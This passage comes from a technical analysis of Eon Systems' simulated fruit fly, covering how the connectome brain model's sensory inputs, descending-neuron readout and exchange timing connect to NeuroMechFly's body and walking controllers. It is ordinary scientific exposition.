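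Even with corrections of this kind, the odour difference between the antennae may be too small for a simulated brain to use. In *The cyborg fly*, a source 15 mm away produced concentrations that differed by less than 1% between the antennae, and neither connectome steered the fly toward it. A strong odour right beside one antenna made the MaleCNS fly turn, but only after the author added another descending neuron to the steering command.

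### Sight

The body model has a camera at each eye. Software corrects the image for the eye's wide field of view and divides it into 721 patches on a hexagonal grid. Each patch represents an ommatidium, one of the small units that make up a compound eye. Together the eyes cover 270 degrees around the head and overlap by about 17 degrees. Each simulated ommatidium receives either the green or the blue channel of the image, to represent two types of ommatidium found in real flies. The model omits a third type, which detects the polarisation of skylight.

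*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes the network that processes these images. It represents the motion-detecting part of the optic lobe, the region of the brain behind each eye, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types in 721 repeating columns. The team took the wiring from two smaller reconstructions, with 1,801 neurons between them, rather than from FlyWire. They combined the two into a typical column and repeated that column across the eye.

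Many neurons in the early visual system do not spike, so the network gives each one a voltage that varies smoothly:

*τ* d*V*<sub>i</sub>/d*t* = −*V*<sub>i</sub> + *V*<sub>rest</sub> + Σ<sub>j</sub> *w*<sub>ij</sub> *f*(*V*<sub>j</sub>) + *e*<sub>i</sub>

*w*<sub>ij</sub> = *α* × *σ* × *N*<sub>ij</sub>

The function *f* passes on positive voltages and blocks negative ones. Only the photoreceptors receive the light input *e*. Each weight combines the synapse count *N*, a sign *σ* and a strength per synapse *α*. Each pair of connected cell types has its own *α*, whereas the FlyWire brain model uses one strength for all synapses.

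The connectome doesn't contain these strengths, so the team found them by training. They fed the network clips from 23 scenes of the animated film *Sintel*, and a separate decoder estimated from the network's activity how each part of the image was moving. The decoder received the activity from only one instant at a time, so it couldn't compare frames, and the simulated neurons had to detect the motion. Training adjusted 734 numbers: 604 synapse strengths, 65 resting voltages and 65 time constants. There are 65 of each because the network treats the two halves of one of its 64 cell types separately. If every possible connection had been free to vary, there would have been about 2.2 billion numbers to adjust.

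Lappalainen and colleagues trained the network without recordings from real neurons, so they could use such recordings to test it. They trained 50 versions and compared the ten best at the task with results from 26 earlier studies, which had established whether each of 32 cell types responds more strongly to light or to dark. The median across the versions was right for all 32 types, and the single best version was right for 30. The networks also identified T4 and T5, the cells known to detect the direction of motion. They made some mistakes. For example, the simulated Tm4 cells responded to brief flashes with the wrong sign.

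In this model, the connections narrow down what the circuit can do but don't determine it by themselves. Networks with the real connections but random values for the 734 parameters still predicted which cells prefer light or dark, but did poorly on the direction of motion. Even after training, some networks had a T4 subtype that preferred downward motion when it should prefer upward, though their average error on the task was less than half a percent higher.

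Wang-Chen and colleagues had connected this network to NeuroMechFly v2 before Eon did. The eye and the network have the same hexagonal grid, so each ommatidium feeds one column. The team ran the best version of the network separately for each eye, at 500 steps per second, and used it to make one virtual fly follow another. The visual neurons came from a connectome, but a short hand-written program replaced the rest of the brain. It looked for patches where activity was, on average, more than seven standard deviations from its normal level, treated them as the other fly, and steered the following fly toward them.

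Eon replaced that program with the FlyWire brain model. Eon says it "pipes in" the activity of each visual neuron to the corresponding neuron in FlyWire. This requires another conversion, because the visual network produces voltages in arbitrary units and the brain model needs spikes. The FlyWire neurons also have their own inputs, which could add to the imported signal or cancel it. *The cyborg fly* removed those inputs and turned the visual activity directly into firing rates. Eon has not described how it handles either problem.

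### Why Eon calls the visual input "decorative"

Sight has little effect on what Eon's fly does, partly because Eon has not connected the most obvious visual behaviour to the body. Flies escape from looming objects, which grow quickly in the field of view as an approaching predator would. In Eon's brain model, activating the neurons that detect looming also activates descending neurons for escape, but the team has not yet given the body an escape movement.

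*The cyborg fly* did use such signals to drive behavior. It fed the output of the same visual model into MaleCNS and tested a drum that rotated around a walking fly. The fly turned with the drum in both directions at about 4 degrees per second, or a full circle in a minute and a half. The difference between left and right was statistically clear over 16 runs per condition. However, shuffled networks steered about as well if they kept either the cell types of the partners or the connections themselves, so the result isn't evidence that the exact wiring matters. The test also replayed visual input recorded while the fly stood still, so turning did not change what the fly saw.

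The drum acted on the body through DNa02, a steering neuron that Eon also reads, so visual input may already slightly affect how Eon's fly moves. An effect as small as the one in MaleCNS would be easy to miss in a short video and would fit Eon's description of its visual input.

A looming disc had a much stronger effect. When it expanded on one side of the walking MaleCNS fly, the giant fibre on that side fired at 114 to 123 Hz, and two other escape neurons fired at 50 to 56 Hz. The author added a detector that signalled take-off when the giant fibre fired twice within 10 ms. The detector signalled take-off in all 16 runs under each of 12 looming conditions, and never for a disc that moved away. The body could walk but not fly, so it stopped instead of taking off.

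The author adopted the detector's two-spike rule after a single spike had caused false alarms, but in a later test with all the senses switched on, the rotating drum still set off the detector in 18 of 20 runs. Looming also triggered take-off in every network in which partners had been shuffled within cell types or synapse counts had been shuffled. BANC never signalled take-off, probably because many cells in its left visual system have no type label, so the software could not match them to cells in the visual model.

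Minnick and colleagues left out the eyes and the motion network, and let nearby objects directly set the firing of the looming-sensitive neurons. Their software also had a written rule for turning away from walls. With the looming signal switched off, the fly spent 233 time steps against a wall, compared with none when it was on. Sight affected the fly's behavior because the system's designers had let it control the body.

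### The missing senses

Eon acknowledges that it implemented only a small subset of the fly's senses. The review *Multimodal Information Processing and Associative Learning in the Insect Brain* lists others, including temperature and humidity sensors on the antennae and touch-sensitive hairs on the legs and thorax. Eon describes no input for these, or for sound, wind or pain. Its account also omits the halteres, small beating organs that detect rotation in flight, though a fly that only walks needs them less.

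The most important omission for a walking fly is proprioception, the sense of the body's own position and movement. In a real leg, some neurons respond to the angle of a joint, others to the direction or speed of its movement, and others to the load on the leg. Eon does not describe any such input to the brain model. The model can send a command to walk forward, but it receives no direct information about whether the legs have moved, slipped or caught on something.

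The body model already computes what these neurons would need. Wang-Chen and colleagues used these readings to compare the strides of the left and right legs, which predicted most of the variation in how far the fly had turned (*r*² = 0.97). They also used joint angles and foot contacts to hold the head steady. Without that correction, a virtual fly on rough ground could not reliably follow another one by sight.

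Adding proprioception to Eon's fly would be harder than reading the joint angles, because the circuits that process much of this information are in the nerve cord, which FlyWire lacks. *The cyborg fly* included the whole nerve cord and a full set of leg sensors, but switched the sensors off whenever a ready-made controller moved the legs.

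## Motor outputs: from a few neurons to movement commands

The FlyWire map stops at the neck, so the brain model lacks the neurons of the nerve cord, which number about 15,000 according to the essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*. Eon Systems therefore reads the brain's commands from the descending neurons, the last point the map covers, and passes them to controllers in the body model.

There is a biological case for reading the brain there. *Descending neuron population dynamics during odor-evoked and spontaneous limb-dependent behaviors* describes these cells as a bottleneck, because only about 1% of the brain's neurons carry its commands to the circuits that move the limbs. Eon reads a small fraction of that 1%, plus one motor neuron:

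| Movement | Neurons Eon reads |
|---|---|
| Walking forward | oDN1 |
| Turning | DNa01 and DNa02 |
| Grooming the antennae | Antennal descending neurons, including aDN1 |
| Feeding | MN9 |

Most types of descending neuron have one cell on each side of the brain, so the readout probably uses about ten of the roughly 140,000 cells. Eon Systems has experimented with a few other descending neurons, including the giant fibre. It lists escape and backward walking among the movements its interface can command, although neither appears in the video.

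Apart from MN9, these neurons act on nerve cord circuits that the simulation lacks, so Eon needs outside evidence of what each one makes a fly do. *Descending control of motor sequences in Drosophila* (Simpson, 2023) reviews the main ways to get this evidence, which are tracing a neuron's connections, recording it while the fly behaves, and switching it on to see what the fly does. One method can give strong evidence of a neuron's role while another gives weak evidence, as with oDN1.

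### oDN1 and forward speed

Sapkal, Mancini and colleagues (2024), in *Neural circuit mechanisms underlying context-specific halting in Drosophila*, came across oDN1 while studying how flies stop. After finding that a neuron called Foxglove makes walking flies halt, they used light to activate it together with P9, a descending neuron that makes flies walk forward and turn. The flies stopped moving forward but kept turning on the spot. Foxglove evidently blocked P9's effect on forward walking but not on turning.

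To find the neuron responsible, the team repeated the pairing in the brain model that Eon now uses. P9 strongly activated a group of other descending neurons, and Foxglove specifically suppressed one of them, oDN1. The team inferred that oDN1 mainly drives forward speed.

Sapkal and colleagues tested this in flies with a light-sensitive channel in oDN1. When the light came on, flies that had been standing still and grooming began to walk. Decapitated flies walked too, so oDN1 can trigger walking through the nerve cord alone. But silencing oDN1 in freely walking flies did not slow them. Silencing another descending neuron, BDN2, did, and in three flies BDN2's activity closely followed forward speed. The team suggests that oDN1 may be redundant, or that flies use it only in certain situations.

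Switching on oDN1 makes a fly walk, but a fly can walk at normal speed without it. BDN2 looks like the better readout for setting the body's speed, and Eon hasn't explained why it preferred oDN1. The experiments also don't show how walking speed changes with oDN1's firing rate, which a programmer would need to know to convert firing rate into speed.

Walking speed may depend on several neurons rather than a single one. The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* (2026) describes a newer study from the same laboratory, in which flies walked faster when researchers stimulated several descending neurons together.

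### DNa01, DNa02 and turning

The evidence for the steering neurons is stronger. In *Fine-grained descending control of steering in walking Drosophila*, Yang, Brezovec and colleagues (2024) imaged 16 types of descending neuron that reach at least two legs on the same side of the body, while flies walked on a ball that turned under their feet. In five types, including DNa01 and DNa02, the difference in activity between the left and right cells tracked how fast the fly was turning, and this difference changed before the turning did. Only DNg34 showed a graded relationship with forward speed.

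The team then tested whether DNa02 causes turns. They bred otherwise genetically identical flies, some of which by chance had a light-sensitive channel in one of the two DNa02 cells, while others had it in neither. A 200 ms pulse of light made flies with the channel turn toward the side of the stimulated cell without changing their forward speed. All three legs on that side took shorter strides, mostly because of changes while the legs were off the ground. Silencing one DNa02 cell tended to turn flies away from that cell's side, but the effect was not statistically significant. Activating both cells slowed the flies without changing their heading.

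Yang and colleagues did not stimulate DNa01. Rayshubskiy, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, recorded both DNa01 and DNa02 with electrodes. In four flies, they recorded the left and right DNa02 cells at the same time and found that turning speed rose almost in proportion to the difference between their firing rates. Recordings from pairs of DNa01 cells gave similar results. A burst in DNa02 preceded a large, brief turn, while a burst of the same size in DNa01 preceded a smaller, more sustained one.

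These recordings also suggest that as activity rises in the DNa02 cell on one side, it falls in the cell on the other. The connections into DNa02 tend to excite one cell while inhibiting its partner, and both changes turn the fly in the same direction. In the brain model, inhibition has no effect on a silent neuron, so unless Eon gives both cells some background input, its fly has only the excitatory half of this mechanism.

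### From a firing rate to a command

The software has to turn these firing rates into numbers that a controller can use. Eon has not published its rules, but *The cyborg fly* gives a simple set for the same kind of body. Its program averages each neuron's rate over 100 ms and then computes

forward drive = *r*(DNg100) / 150 Hz

turn = [*r*(left DNa02) − *r*(right DNa02)] / 50 Hz

Here *r* is a firing rate, and DNg100 is another descending neuron that makes flies walk forward. If DNg100 fires at 75 Hz, the forward drive is 0.5. If the left DNa02 fires at 30 Hz and the right at 10 Hz, the turn command is 0.4 to the left.

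The use of a left-right difference and the direction of the turn come from biology, but the values 150 and 50 are design choices. If the 50 were 25, the same spikes would produce a turn command twice as large, and the fly would follow a different path.

Eon Systems chose its own values by hand. To reproduce the demonstration, an outsider would need several things that Eon has not disclosed:

- the gain for each neuron, meaning how much movement one extra spike per second produces
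- the threshold at which antennal activity starts the grooming movement, and the level at which the movement ends
- the period over which the software averages spikes
- the way it combines DNa01 with DNa02, which predict turns of different size and duration
- the rule, if there is one, for what the body does when two commands arrive together.

Eon suggests that recordings from real descending neurons could replace some of this guesswork. Rayshubskiy and colleagues have measured how DNa02's firing rate relates to turning, but their measurements can't be used directly in the software because they apply to real cells, and the brain model's absolute firing rates are unreliable. A programmer would first have to compare the simulated DNa02's rate with the real neuron's in the same situation.

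A readout can also produce convincing movement when it has no biological basis. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) trained an artificial network to convert the activity of a simulated worm's neurons into the leg movements of a fly, and the fly walked realistically. They concluded that "a functioning interface is not necessarily a meaningful one". Eon's readout is much better grounded, because experiments on real flies link each neuron it uses to the movement that neuron controls. But the programmer still chooses the size of every response and, if able to watch the result, will naturally keep the values that look right.

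### Steering wheel, pedals and a thousand other controls

Eon compares its readout to the controls of a car. The positions of the steering wheel, accelerator and brake let you predict a good deal about where the car will go without simulating the engine. Eon argues that a few descending neurons can similarly indicate what the fly's body should do, and lower-level controllers can handle the details.

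In *Descending networks transform command signals into population motor control*, Braun, Hurtak and colleagues (2024) investigated whether a few descending neurons control a fly in this way. They began with three "command-like" types, each of which can trigger a whole behaviour when activated: P9 for walking forward, aDN2 for grooming the antennae and MDN for walking backward. They activated one type with a laser aimed at the fly's neck and simultaneously imaged the axons that other descending neurons send to the nerve cord.

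Many of those other neurons also became active. A possible explanation from the connectome is that the command-like cells connect directly to other descending neurons inside the brain. P9 contacts 32 of them, aDN2 contacts 23 and MDN contacts 14. Mostly the same populations were active when flies walked backward or groomed naturally. The match was weaker for forward walking, because P9 stimulation also activated a small group of neurons that was inactive when flies walked spontaneously.

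The team cut off the flies' heads to test whether these extra neurons matter. A decapitated fly can stand and move for hours, and light can still activate the severed axons in its nerve cord, but those axons can no longer recruit other neurons through the brain. Headless flies still walked backward when MDN was active. They only contracted their abdomens when P9 was active, and they moved their front legs toward the neck but did not groom when aDN2 was active.

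Braun and colleagues then tested nine more types, three of which are in Eon's readout. Activating DNa01 or DNa02 made intact flies turn, but not headless ones. In headless flies, activating aDN1 produced only uncoordinated front-leg movements. In general, the more descending neurons a cell contacts, the more of the behaviour it triggers was lost in headless flies.

On this evidence, the car comparison works fairly well for oDN1, which makes even headless flies walk. It works badly for DNa01, DNa02 and aDN1 as an account of how a fly moves, because each needs other descending neurons to produce its full behaviour.

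Eon could fairly answer that its comparison to a driver's hands on the wheel is about prediction. The hands show where the car is going, regardless of how the rest of the car works, and the difference in activity between the two DNa02 cells does predict how fast an intact fly turns. The brain model also includes the connections between descending neurons, so activating DNa02 can activate the others too, but the software ignores their activity. In its post, Eon cites Braun and colleagues and similarly concedes that the interface is a deliberately simplified layer on top of a much richer system.

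That defence fails when the neurons Eon reads and the ones it ignores signal different movements. Yang and colleagues studied another steering neuron, DNg13, which lengthens the strides on the outside of a turn, whereas DNa02 shortens those on the inside. Flies tend to use DNg13 when they speed up through a turn and DNa02 when they slow down. The two receive signals from largely separate sets of neurons, so the brain can activate one without the other. Eon does not list DNg13 in its readout, so if the simulated brain activated only DNg13, the body would go straight ahead.

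The fly has about 1,300 descending neurons, and Eon reads fewer than 1% of them. Eon can test whether the brain model activates the expected cells for the behaviours Eon has chosen, but activity in the rest has no effect on the body, so Eon can't discover a behaviour it did not plan for.

### When walking and grooming compete

In Eon's video, the fly stops walking before it grooms. Eon does not explain whether the simulated brain switches off oDN1 at that moment or the software gives grooming priority.

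Braun and colleagues found that descending neurons fall into groups that mostly excite their own members and inhibit other groups. The antennal grooming neurons belong to a different group from those for walking and steering, so activity in the grooming group might quiet oDN1 in the brain model without an extra rule.

Real flies also depend on neurons outside the brain. Sapkal and colleagues identified six neurons, which they named Brake, that have cell bodies in the nerve cord and axons running up to the brain. During grooming, Brake neurons halt the fly and stiffen the legs it is standing on. When the team silenced them in flies covered with powder, the flies still groomed but kept interrupting their grooming to walk. Decapitated flies without working Brake neurons often lost their balance and tripped.

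The main inputs that activate Brake during grooming are in the nerve cord, so the FlyWire model can't reproduce this mechanism in full. Foxglove, the neuron that blocks oDN1, does not seem to take Brake's place. In the team's simulations, touching the head bristles activated a grooming command but not Foxglove. Eon could settle what stopped the legs by publishing oDN1's firing rate before and during a grooming bout. If oDN1 kept firing while the fly stood still, the software must have stopped them.

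### What makes oDN1 fire

Since the brain model can't start a movement by itself, something must make the fly walk before it touches the food. Eon describes the foraging fly as wandering until it detects a cue, but doesn't explain what drives the wandering.

Taste is unlikely to have made the fly start walking. Sugar activates Foxglove in the brain model, and Foxglove inhibits oDN1, so sugar should slow the fly down. Sapkal and colleagues found that stimulating the sugar neurons in real flies also activated Foxglove, more strongly if the fly was hungry. When they silenced Foxglove and gave flies a choice between plain and sugared paper, the flies no longer stayed on the sugared paper. Eon attributes feeding, turning and slowing near food to taste, but not the start of walking.

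In the hobbyist's laptop rebuild, direct stimulation of P9, rather than sugar, made the fly walk, and *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* infers that Eon does the same. Eon's post does not mention P9, so this is unconfirmed, but it would work because P9 strongly activates oDN1 in the brain model. *The cyborg fly* similarly kept its fly walking with a constant 200 Hz input to DNg100. Eon might instead have given the walking controller a default speed, in which case the fly would walk even with oDN1 silent.

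In a living fly, the drive to walk comes largely from the brain. Sapkal and colleagues note that decapitated flies lack the forward drive of intact ones, even though their nerve cords can still produce walking. One source of this drive is BPN, a group of neurons higher in the brain that activate descending neurons. The connectome includes these cells, but the model lacks the internal activity that would make them fire.

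If Eon does use a constant input, a setting in the program makes the fly walk, and the brain model interrupts or redirects the walk. Sapkal and colleagues simulated P9 and the sugar neurons together at many rates and found that oDN1's firing depended on the balance between them. When they removed Foxglove from the simulation, sugar suppressed oDN1 less. The wiring therefore provides a route by which food can stop a walking fly. Whether the fly stops depends on the strength of both inputs, which people would have chosen in Eon's simulation.

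Stimulating P9 could also affect steering, because Braun and colleagues found direct excitatory connections from P9 to DNa02. If the wiring on the left and right sides of FlyWire differs slightly, equal input to both P9 cells could produce unequal activity in the two DNa02 cells. The fly would then drift to one side, and a viewer could easily mistake the drift for a choice. Such a wiring difference may be why the rebuilt fly turned slightly left, which its author could not explain.

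### Working in steps of 15 milliseconds

Eon's brain and body models exchange data every 15 ms, or about 67 times a second. If the software calculated firing rates from each 15 ms interval separately, one spike would give 67 Hz and two would give 133 Hz, with no values in between.

Averaging over several exchanges gives a finer reading but makes it less current. The table shows the trade-off for a turn command that uses the 50 Hz divisor from *The cyborg fly*. The last column is the average age of the spikes in the reading, which is half the averaging period.

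| Averaging period | Rate represented by one spike | Change in turn command from one spike | Average age of the spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 exchange (15 ms) | 67 Hz | 1.33 | 7.5 ms |
| 2 exchanges (30 ms) | 33 Hz | 0.67 | 15 ms |
| 7 exchanges (105 ms) | 9.5 Hz | 0.19 | 53 ms |
| 20 exchanges (300 ms) | 3.3 Hz | 0.07 | 150 ms |

Without averaging, one extra spike in the left DNa02 would change the command from straight ahead to a sharp left turn, and 15 ms later the command might change back. The fly in the video walks smoothly, so either Eon's software averages the spikes or the controller responds slowly enough to smooth out these changes.

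For walking, 15 ms between exchanges is short enough. Flies take about 11 steps a second with each leg, so there are about six exchanges in each 91 ms stepping cycle. The controller times the individual steps, so the brain model doesn't have to. For steering, Rayshubskiy and colleagues found an average lag of about 150 ms between activity in the steering neurons and the turn, though some of it may come from the inertia of the ball under the fly. That lag is as long as ten exchanges, so a delay of one more would hardly be noticeable.

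Feeding also leaves time to spare. In *The cyborg fly*, with the male connectome, the proboscis began to extend 54 to 81 ms after sugar touched the labellum. With the female one, it took 75 to 306 ms. Even the fastest response took more than three exchanges to begin.

Fast reactions are harder to simulate. In the network that Minnick and colleagues built with the same neuron model, a signal from the looming-sensitive neurons reached the descending neurons within 6 ms, and an odour signal did so within 12 ms. Both times are shorter than one exchange, so the brain model could have a response ready before the body was due to receive it. The exchange would then cause most of the delay.

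Waiting for the next exchange would disrupt escape most. In a real fly, the motor neuron for the jump fires about 0.3 ms after the giant fibre, so a wait of up to 15 ms could make this step 50 times longer. Counting spikes once per exchange would also lose timing information. The take-off detector in *The cyborg fly* checks for two giant fibre spikes within 10 ms. Two spikes exactly 10 ms apart would fall into different 15 ms periods two times out of three, and a program that checked each period separately would miss them. Eon could avoid this by detecting the pair inside the brain model, but the jump would still have to wait for the next exchange.

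The interval also limits which rhythms can pass between the two models. Readings taken 67 times a second can't capture anything that repeats more than about 33 times a second. That is fast enough for walking but too slow for most sounds and for the wings, which beat about 200 times a second and complete three strokes between exchanges. The main flight muscles keep up this rhythm by responding to their own stretching, so the brain doesn't have to time each stroke. But the small steering muscles contract in step with spikes from their motor neurons, and a controller that adjusted them on every stroke would need new information at least every 5 ms.

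## The virtual body and how it walks and turns

Controllers attached to the virtual body convert a command such as "turn left" into instructions for each leg, and MuJoCo computes the resulting movement. Eon took the body, NeuroMechFly v2, from a laboratory at EPFL, a university in Lausanne, Switzerland.

### A shell with 87 joints

For the first version of NeuroMechFly, published in 2022, the laboratory encased an adult female fly in resin and X-rayed it in enough detail to show the cuticle, muscles and internal organs. EPFL's *The NeuroMechFly Model* shows the next steps. Software separated the fly from the background and turned its outer surface into a 3D mesh. The laboratory then cut the mesh into rigid parts, reassembled them in a natural resting pose and connected them with joints. The model has the fly's outer shape but none of its internal anatomy.

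Eon says the virtual body has 87 joints, which matches EPFL's list. Each "joint" on the list is a single direction of movement. A fly's leg can swing, roll and twist where it meets the thorax, so the software puts three joints there.

| Part of the body | Joints | What moves them |
|---|---|---|
| Legs, down to the base of the foot | 42 (7 per leg) | The walking controller |
| Segments of the feet | 24 (4 per leg) | Contact with the ground; they bend passively |
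| Antennae | 18 (9 per side) | Outside forces, unless the user drives them |
| Neck | 3 | A separate head controller, if the user adds one |

This list has no joints for the wings, halteres, abdomen or proboscis. Eon's total leaves none for the proboscis either, although the video shows the fly feeding with it. Eon must have added that movement without counting it, or produced it another way.

### Forces, friction and sticky feet

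MuJoCo advances the body in very short time steps. In each one, it solves an equation of motion for all the joints together:

*M* × acceleration + *c* = *τ* + *J*<sup>T</sup>*f*

*M* describes how the body's mass resists acceleration at each joint, and *c* combines gravity and the forces that arise from the motion. *τ* stands for the joint torques and *f* for the contact forces. *J*<sup>T</sup> converts the contact forces into their effect on each joint.

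MuJoCo uses the current joint angles to locate every body part and find which parts are touching. It sets the torque at each driven joint in proportion to the gap between the angle requested by the controller and the actual angle. Wang-Chen and colleagues set this ratio, called the gain, to 45 for their walking tests. With the same gain and the units in *The cyborg fly*, a joint 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) short of its target receives a torque of 4.5 micronewton-millimetres. MuJoCo then finds the contact forces that stop the feet from sinking into the ground and, through friction, resist sliding. It uses all the forces to calculate the accelerations, then updates the velocities and positions.

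*The cyborg fly* simulated this kind of walking in time steps of 0.1 ms. If Eon uses the same value, 150 steps fit into the 15 ms between exchanges with the brain model. At every step, the controller supplies 42 target angles and six on/off switches for the grip of the feet, so it would turn each pair of command numbers into 7,200 values between exchanges.

The switches control adhesion. Insects have sticky pads on their feet that can hold more than 100 times their body weight, yet they lift their legs with little apparent effort. Nobody knows how *Drosophila* does this. Wang-Chen and colleagues modeled the grip as an extra force that presses the tip of the leg against the surface to increase friction. The software turns this force on while the leg is planted and off while it swings forward. Without adhesion, the virtual fly slipped on slopes as gentle as 30 degrees, but with it the fly could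 climb a vertical wall and sometimes walk on overhanging surfaces.

### What changed after 2022, and the missing muscles

The 2022 body could replay recorded movements and walk while tethered, but it was not suited to moving freely through a world. For v2, the team replaced the physics engine PyBullet with MuJoCo and added adhesion, rough terrain and the simulated eyes and odour sensors. They also corrected the position of the front legs, gave the neck two more directions of movement and divided each antenna into segments. Steps recorded from tethered flies had looked unnatural when the virtual fly turned or crossed rough ground, so the team replaced them with new recordings of freely walking flies.

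Özdil, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Musculoskeletal simulation of limb movement biomechanics in Drosophila melanogaster*, note that the earlier body's legs had simplified muscles made from opposing springs and dampers. In this respect, it was closer to a real fly than the newer version, which has no muscles and moves its joints directly toward their target angles.

About 69 motor neurons control the roughly 19 muscles in a real fly's leg. Muscles can only pull, so moving a joint back and forth takes at least two. Some muscles cross more than one joint. The joints also have elasticity and damping, which can help or resist a movement. NeuroMechFly v2 has no muscles or motors that respond to a motor neuron's spikes, so someone would have to add them before the spikes could move the body.

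Özdil and colleagues have started to fill this gap. Their model of the front leg has 15 muscle units, representing 12 of the 19 muscle groups. They left out the muscles in the tibia, the segment below the knee, because their X-ray data covered only part of it. They also estimated many muscle properties by searching for values that reproduced recorded movements. Measurements are scarce for simpler bodies too. *The embodied brain*, by two of NeuroMechFly's developers, notes that modellers often choose the strength of a body's actuators freely because it is hard to measure.

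### Six oscillators and three recorded steps

Central pattern generators are circuits that produce a rhythm without receiving a rhythmic input. Those for walking are in the fly's nerve cord, so Eon's brain model lacks them. NeuroMechFly v2 replaces them with six mathematical oscillators, one for each leg. Each oscillator has a phase *θ*, which tracks how far the leg is through its step, and an amplitude *r*, which sets the size of the step:

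d*θ*<sub>i</sub>/d*t* = 2π*ν*<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>j</sub> *r*<sub>j</sub> *w*<sub>ij</sub> sin(*θ*<sub>j</sub> − *θ*<sub>i</sub> − *φ*<sub>ij</sub>)

d*r*<sub>i</sub>/d*t* = *α*<sub>i</sub>(*R*<sub>i</sub> − *r*<sub>i</sub>)

The first term of the phase equation moves leg *i* through its step at *ν* cycles per second, normally 12. The sum keeps that leg in time with the others. The intended phase difference between two legs is *φ*, and the strength of the pull toward it is *w*, which is 10 for every pair.

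In the tripod gait, the front and hind legs on one side move together with the middle leg on the other. The remaining three legs are half a cycle behind, so the two groups take turns swinging. If one leg falls 0.1 radians behind, the other five together add 5 × 10 × sin(0.1), or about 5 radians per second, to its normal 75, so it moves about 7% faster and catches up. With other values of *φ*, the same equations produce gaits in which only one or two legs swing at a time.

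The amplitude equation moves *r* toward its target *R*. With *α* at its standard value of 20 per second, *r* covers 63% of the distance in 50 ms. EPFL's *Controlling locomotion with CPGs* describes this basic network as running without sensory feedback.

The oscillators supply timing and size, and the shape of the movement comes from a recording of a real step. At each moment, the software looks up where each joint was at that phase of the recording and sets

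target angle = neutral angle + *r* × (recorded angle − neutral angle)

The neutral angle is the joint's angle at the start of the swing. When *r* is 1, the leg repeats the recorded step exactly. At 0.5, each joint moves half as far from its neutral angle, and at 0 the leg stays still.

Wang-Chen and colleagues made the recording by filming a female fly as it walked straight through a chamber 12 mm long. Prisms along the sides gave the camera three views of the fly. The team marked the fly's joint positions by hand in 0.3 seconds of film and cut the movement into 16 steps, then discarded seven whose end did not match their beginning. They tried 30 combinations of one front-leg, one middle-leg and one hind-leg step from the rest. They kept the combination that carried the virtual fly farthest forward with the least sideways drift, and mirrored it for the legs on the other side.

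On flat ground, the oscillators only repeat these three steps, changing their size, timing and direction. The steps run faster than they did in life. The team adjusted each recorded step to last 135 ms, but at 12 cycles per second it takes 83 ms. If Eon kept this recording, its virtual fly combines the brain wiring, shell and gait of three different females.

### What happens when a leg gets stuck

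Oscillators with no feedback work well on flat ground, but when a leg drops into a gap, they keep driving it through its recorded step. Wang-Chen and colleagues compared them with a controller that has no oscillators and instead gives each leg a score. The leg with the highest positive score steps next, and the state of each leg raises or lowers the scores of its neighbours. A swinging leg strongly lowers the score of the leg in front of it, so the fly doesn't lift both at once. A leg that has just landed raises the scores of the leg in front and the one opposite. A leg near the end of its stance raises the scores of the leg behind and the one opposite.

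Each controller ran 20 times on four kinds of ground. The oscillators were faster on flat ground, but the controller based on scores coped better with gaps and raised blocks. In *Overcome complex terrain with a hybrid controller*, Stimpfling and Wang-Chen explain how to combine the oscillators with feedback from the legs. This hybrid controller was about as fast as the oscillators on flat ground, and faster than the other two controllers on every rough surface.

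The hybrid controller adds two corrections to the oscillators:

- **Overstretching.** If the tip of a leg is more than 0.05 mm lower than that of the third most extended leg, it has probably fallen into a gap, and the software pulls it up.
- **Stumbling.** If the lower part of a swinging leg meets a force that pushes against the direction of travel, it has probably hit an obstacle, and the software lifts it higher.

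When a front leg stumbles, the software corrects for it by changing the target angles of four of the leg's joints in increments of 0.03 radians (1.7 degrees) every 0.45 ms. It stops increasing the correction after 8 ms and returns the leg to its normal path once the obstacle is gone. The correction also varies with the phase of the step and is largest in the middle of the swing.

A whole correction can therefore start and reach its limit between two of Eon's exchanges with the brain model. If Eon uses this controller, its fly can recover from a stumble without involving the simulated brain. The rules resemble reflexes, but people wrote them and chose their thresholds.

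### One turn, with numbers

The hybrid controller receives two commands, one for the left legs and one for the right. The size of each command becomes the target amplitude *R* for the three legs on that side. A positive command runs their oscillators forward, and a negative one runs them backward, which replays the recorded steps in reverse. Equal positive commands make the fly walk straight, and equal negative ones make it back up.

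If both commands fall from 1 to 0.5, the controller shortens the virtual fly's steps but keeps the rate at 12 steps a second. Real flies also step less often when they slow down.

*The cyborg fly* used this controller with a simple rule for calculating the commands. For a left turn,

left command = *D* × (1 − 0.8*a*)

right command = *D*

Here *D* is the forward drive and *a* is the turn command, both between 0 and 1. If *D* is 1 and *a* is 0.4, the right command stays at 1 and the left falls to 0.68. That value of *a* corresponds to a difference of 20 Hz between the two DNa02 neurons.

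With full forward drive, the virtual fly in that study walked at about 14 mm/s, or 1.17 mm per cycle at 12 cycles per second. If step length is proportional to *r*, the right legs still move their side of the body forward 1.17 mm per cycle, while the left legs move theirs only 0.79 mm. The right side therefore gains 0.37 mm on the left. If the feet on the two sides are about 2 mm apart, the body rotates by 0.37/2 radians, or almost 11 degrees, per cycle. A quarter turn takes about eight and a half cycles, or 0.7 seconds.

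| Turn command *a* | Left and right commands | Rotation per cycle | Rotation per second | Radius of the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0° | 0° | Straight |
| 0.2 | 0.84 and 1.00 | 5° | 64° | 11.5 mm |
| 0.4 | 0.68 and 1.00 | 11° | 128° | 5.3 mm |
| 1.0 | 0.20 and 1.00 | 27° | 321° | 1.5 mm |

These figures are estimates because they don't account for slipping and rely on an assumed distance between the feet. Wang-Chen and colleagues provide support for the proportional relationship, since they could accurately predict changes in heading from the difference between left and right strides.

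The body takes time to reach the new turning rate because the amplitude changes gradually. In the example, the left amplitude is 0.92 after 15 ms, 0.80 after 50 ms and 0.70 after 150 ms. This delay also smooths out noisy commands. If one stray reading drops the left command from 1 to 0.2 for a single exchange, the amplitude falls only to 0.79 before it starts to recover. The body could therefore walk fairly smoothly even if the controller didn't average spikes. The smoothing fails if the command becomes negative, because the oscillators then reverse direction immediately.

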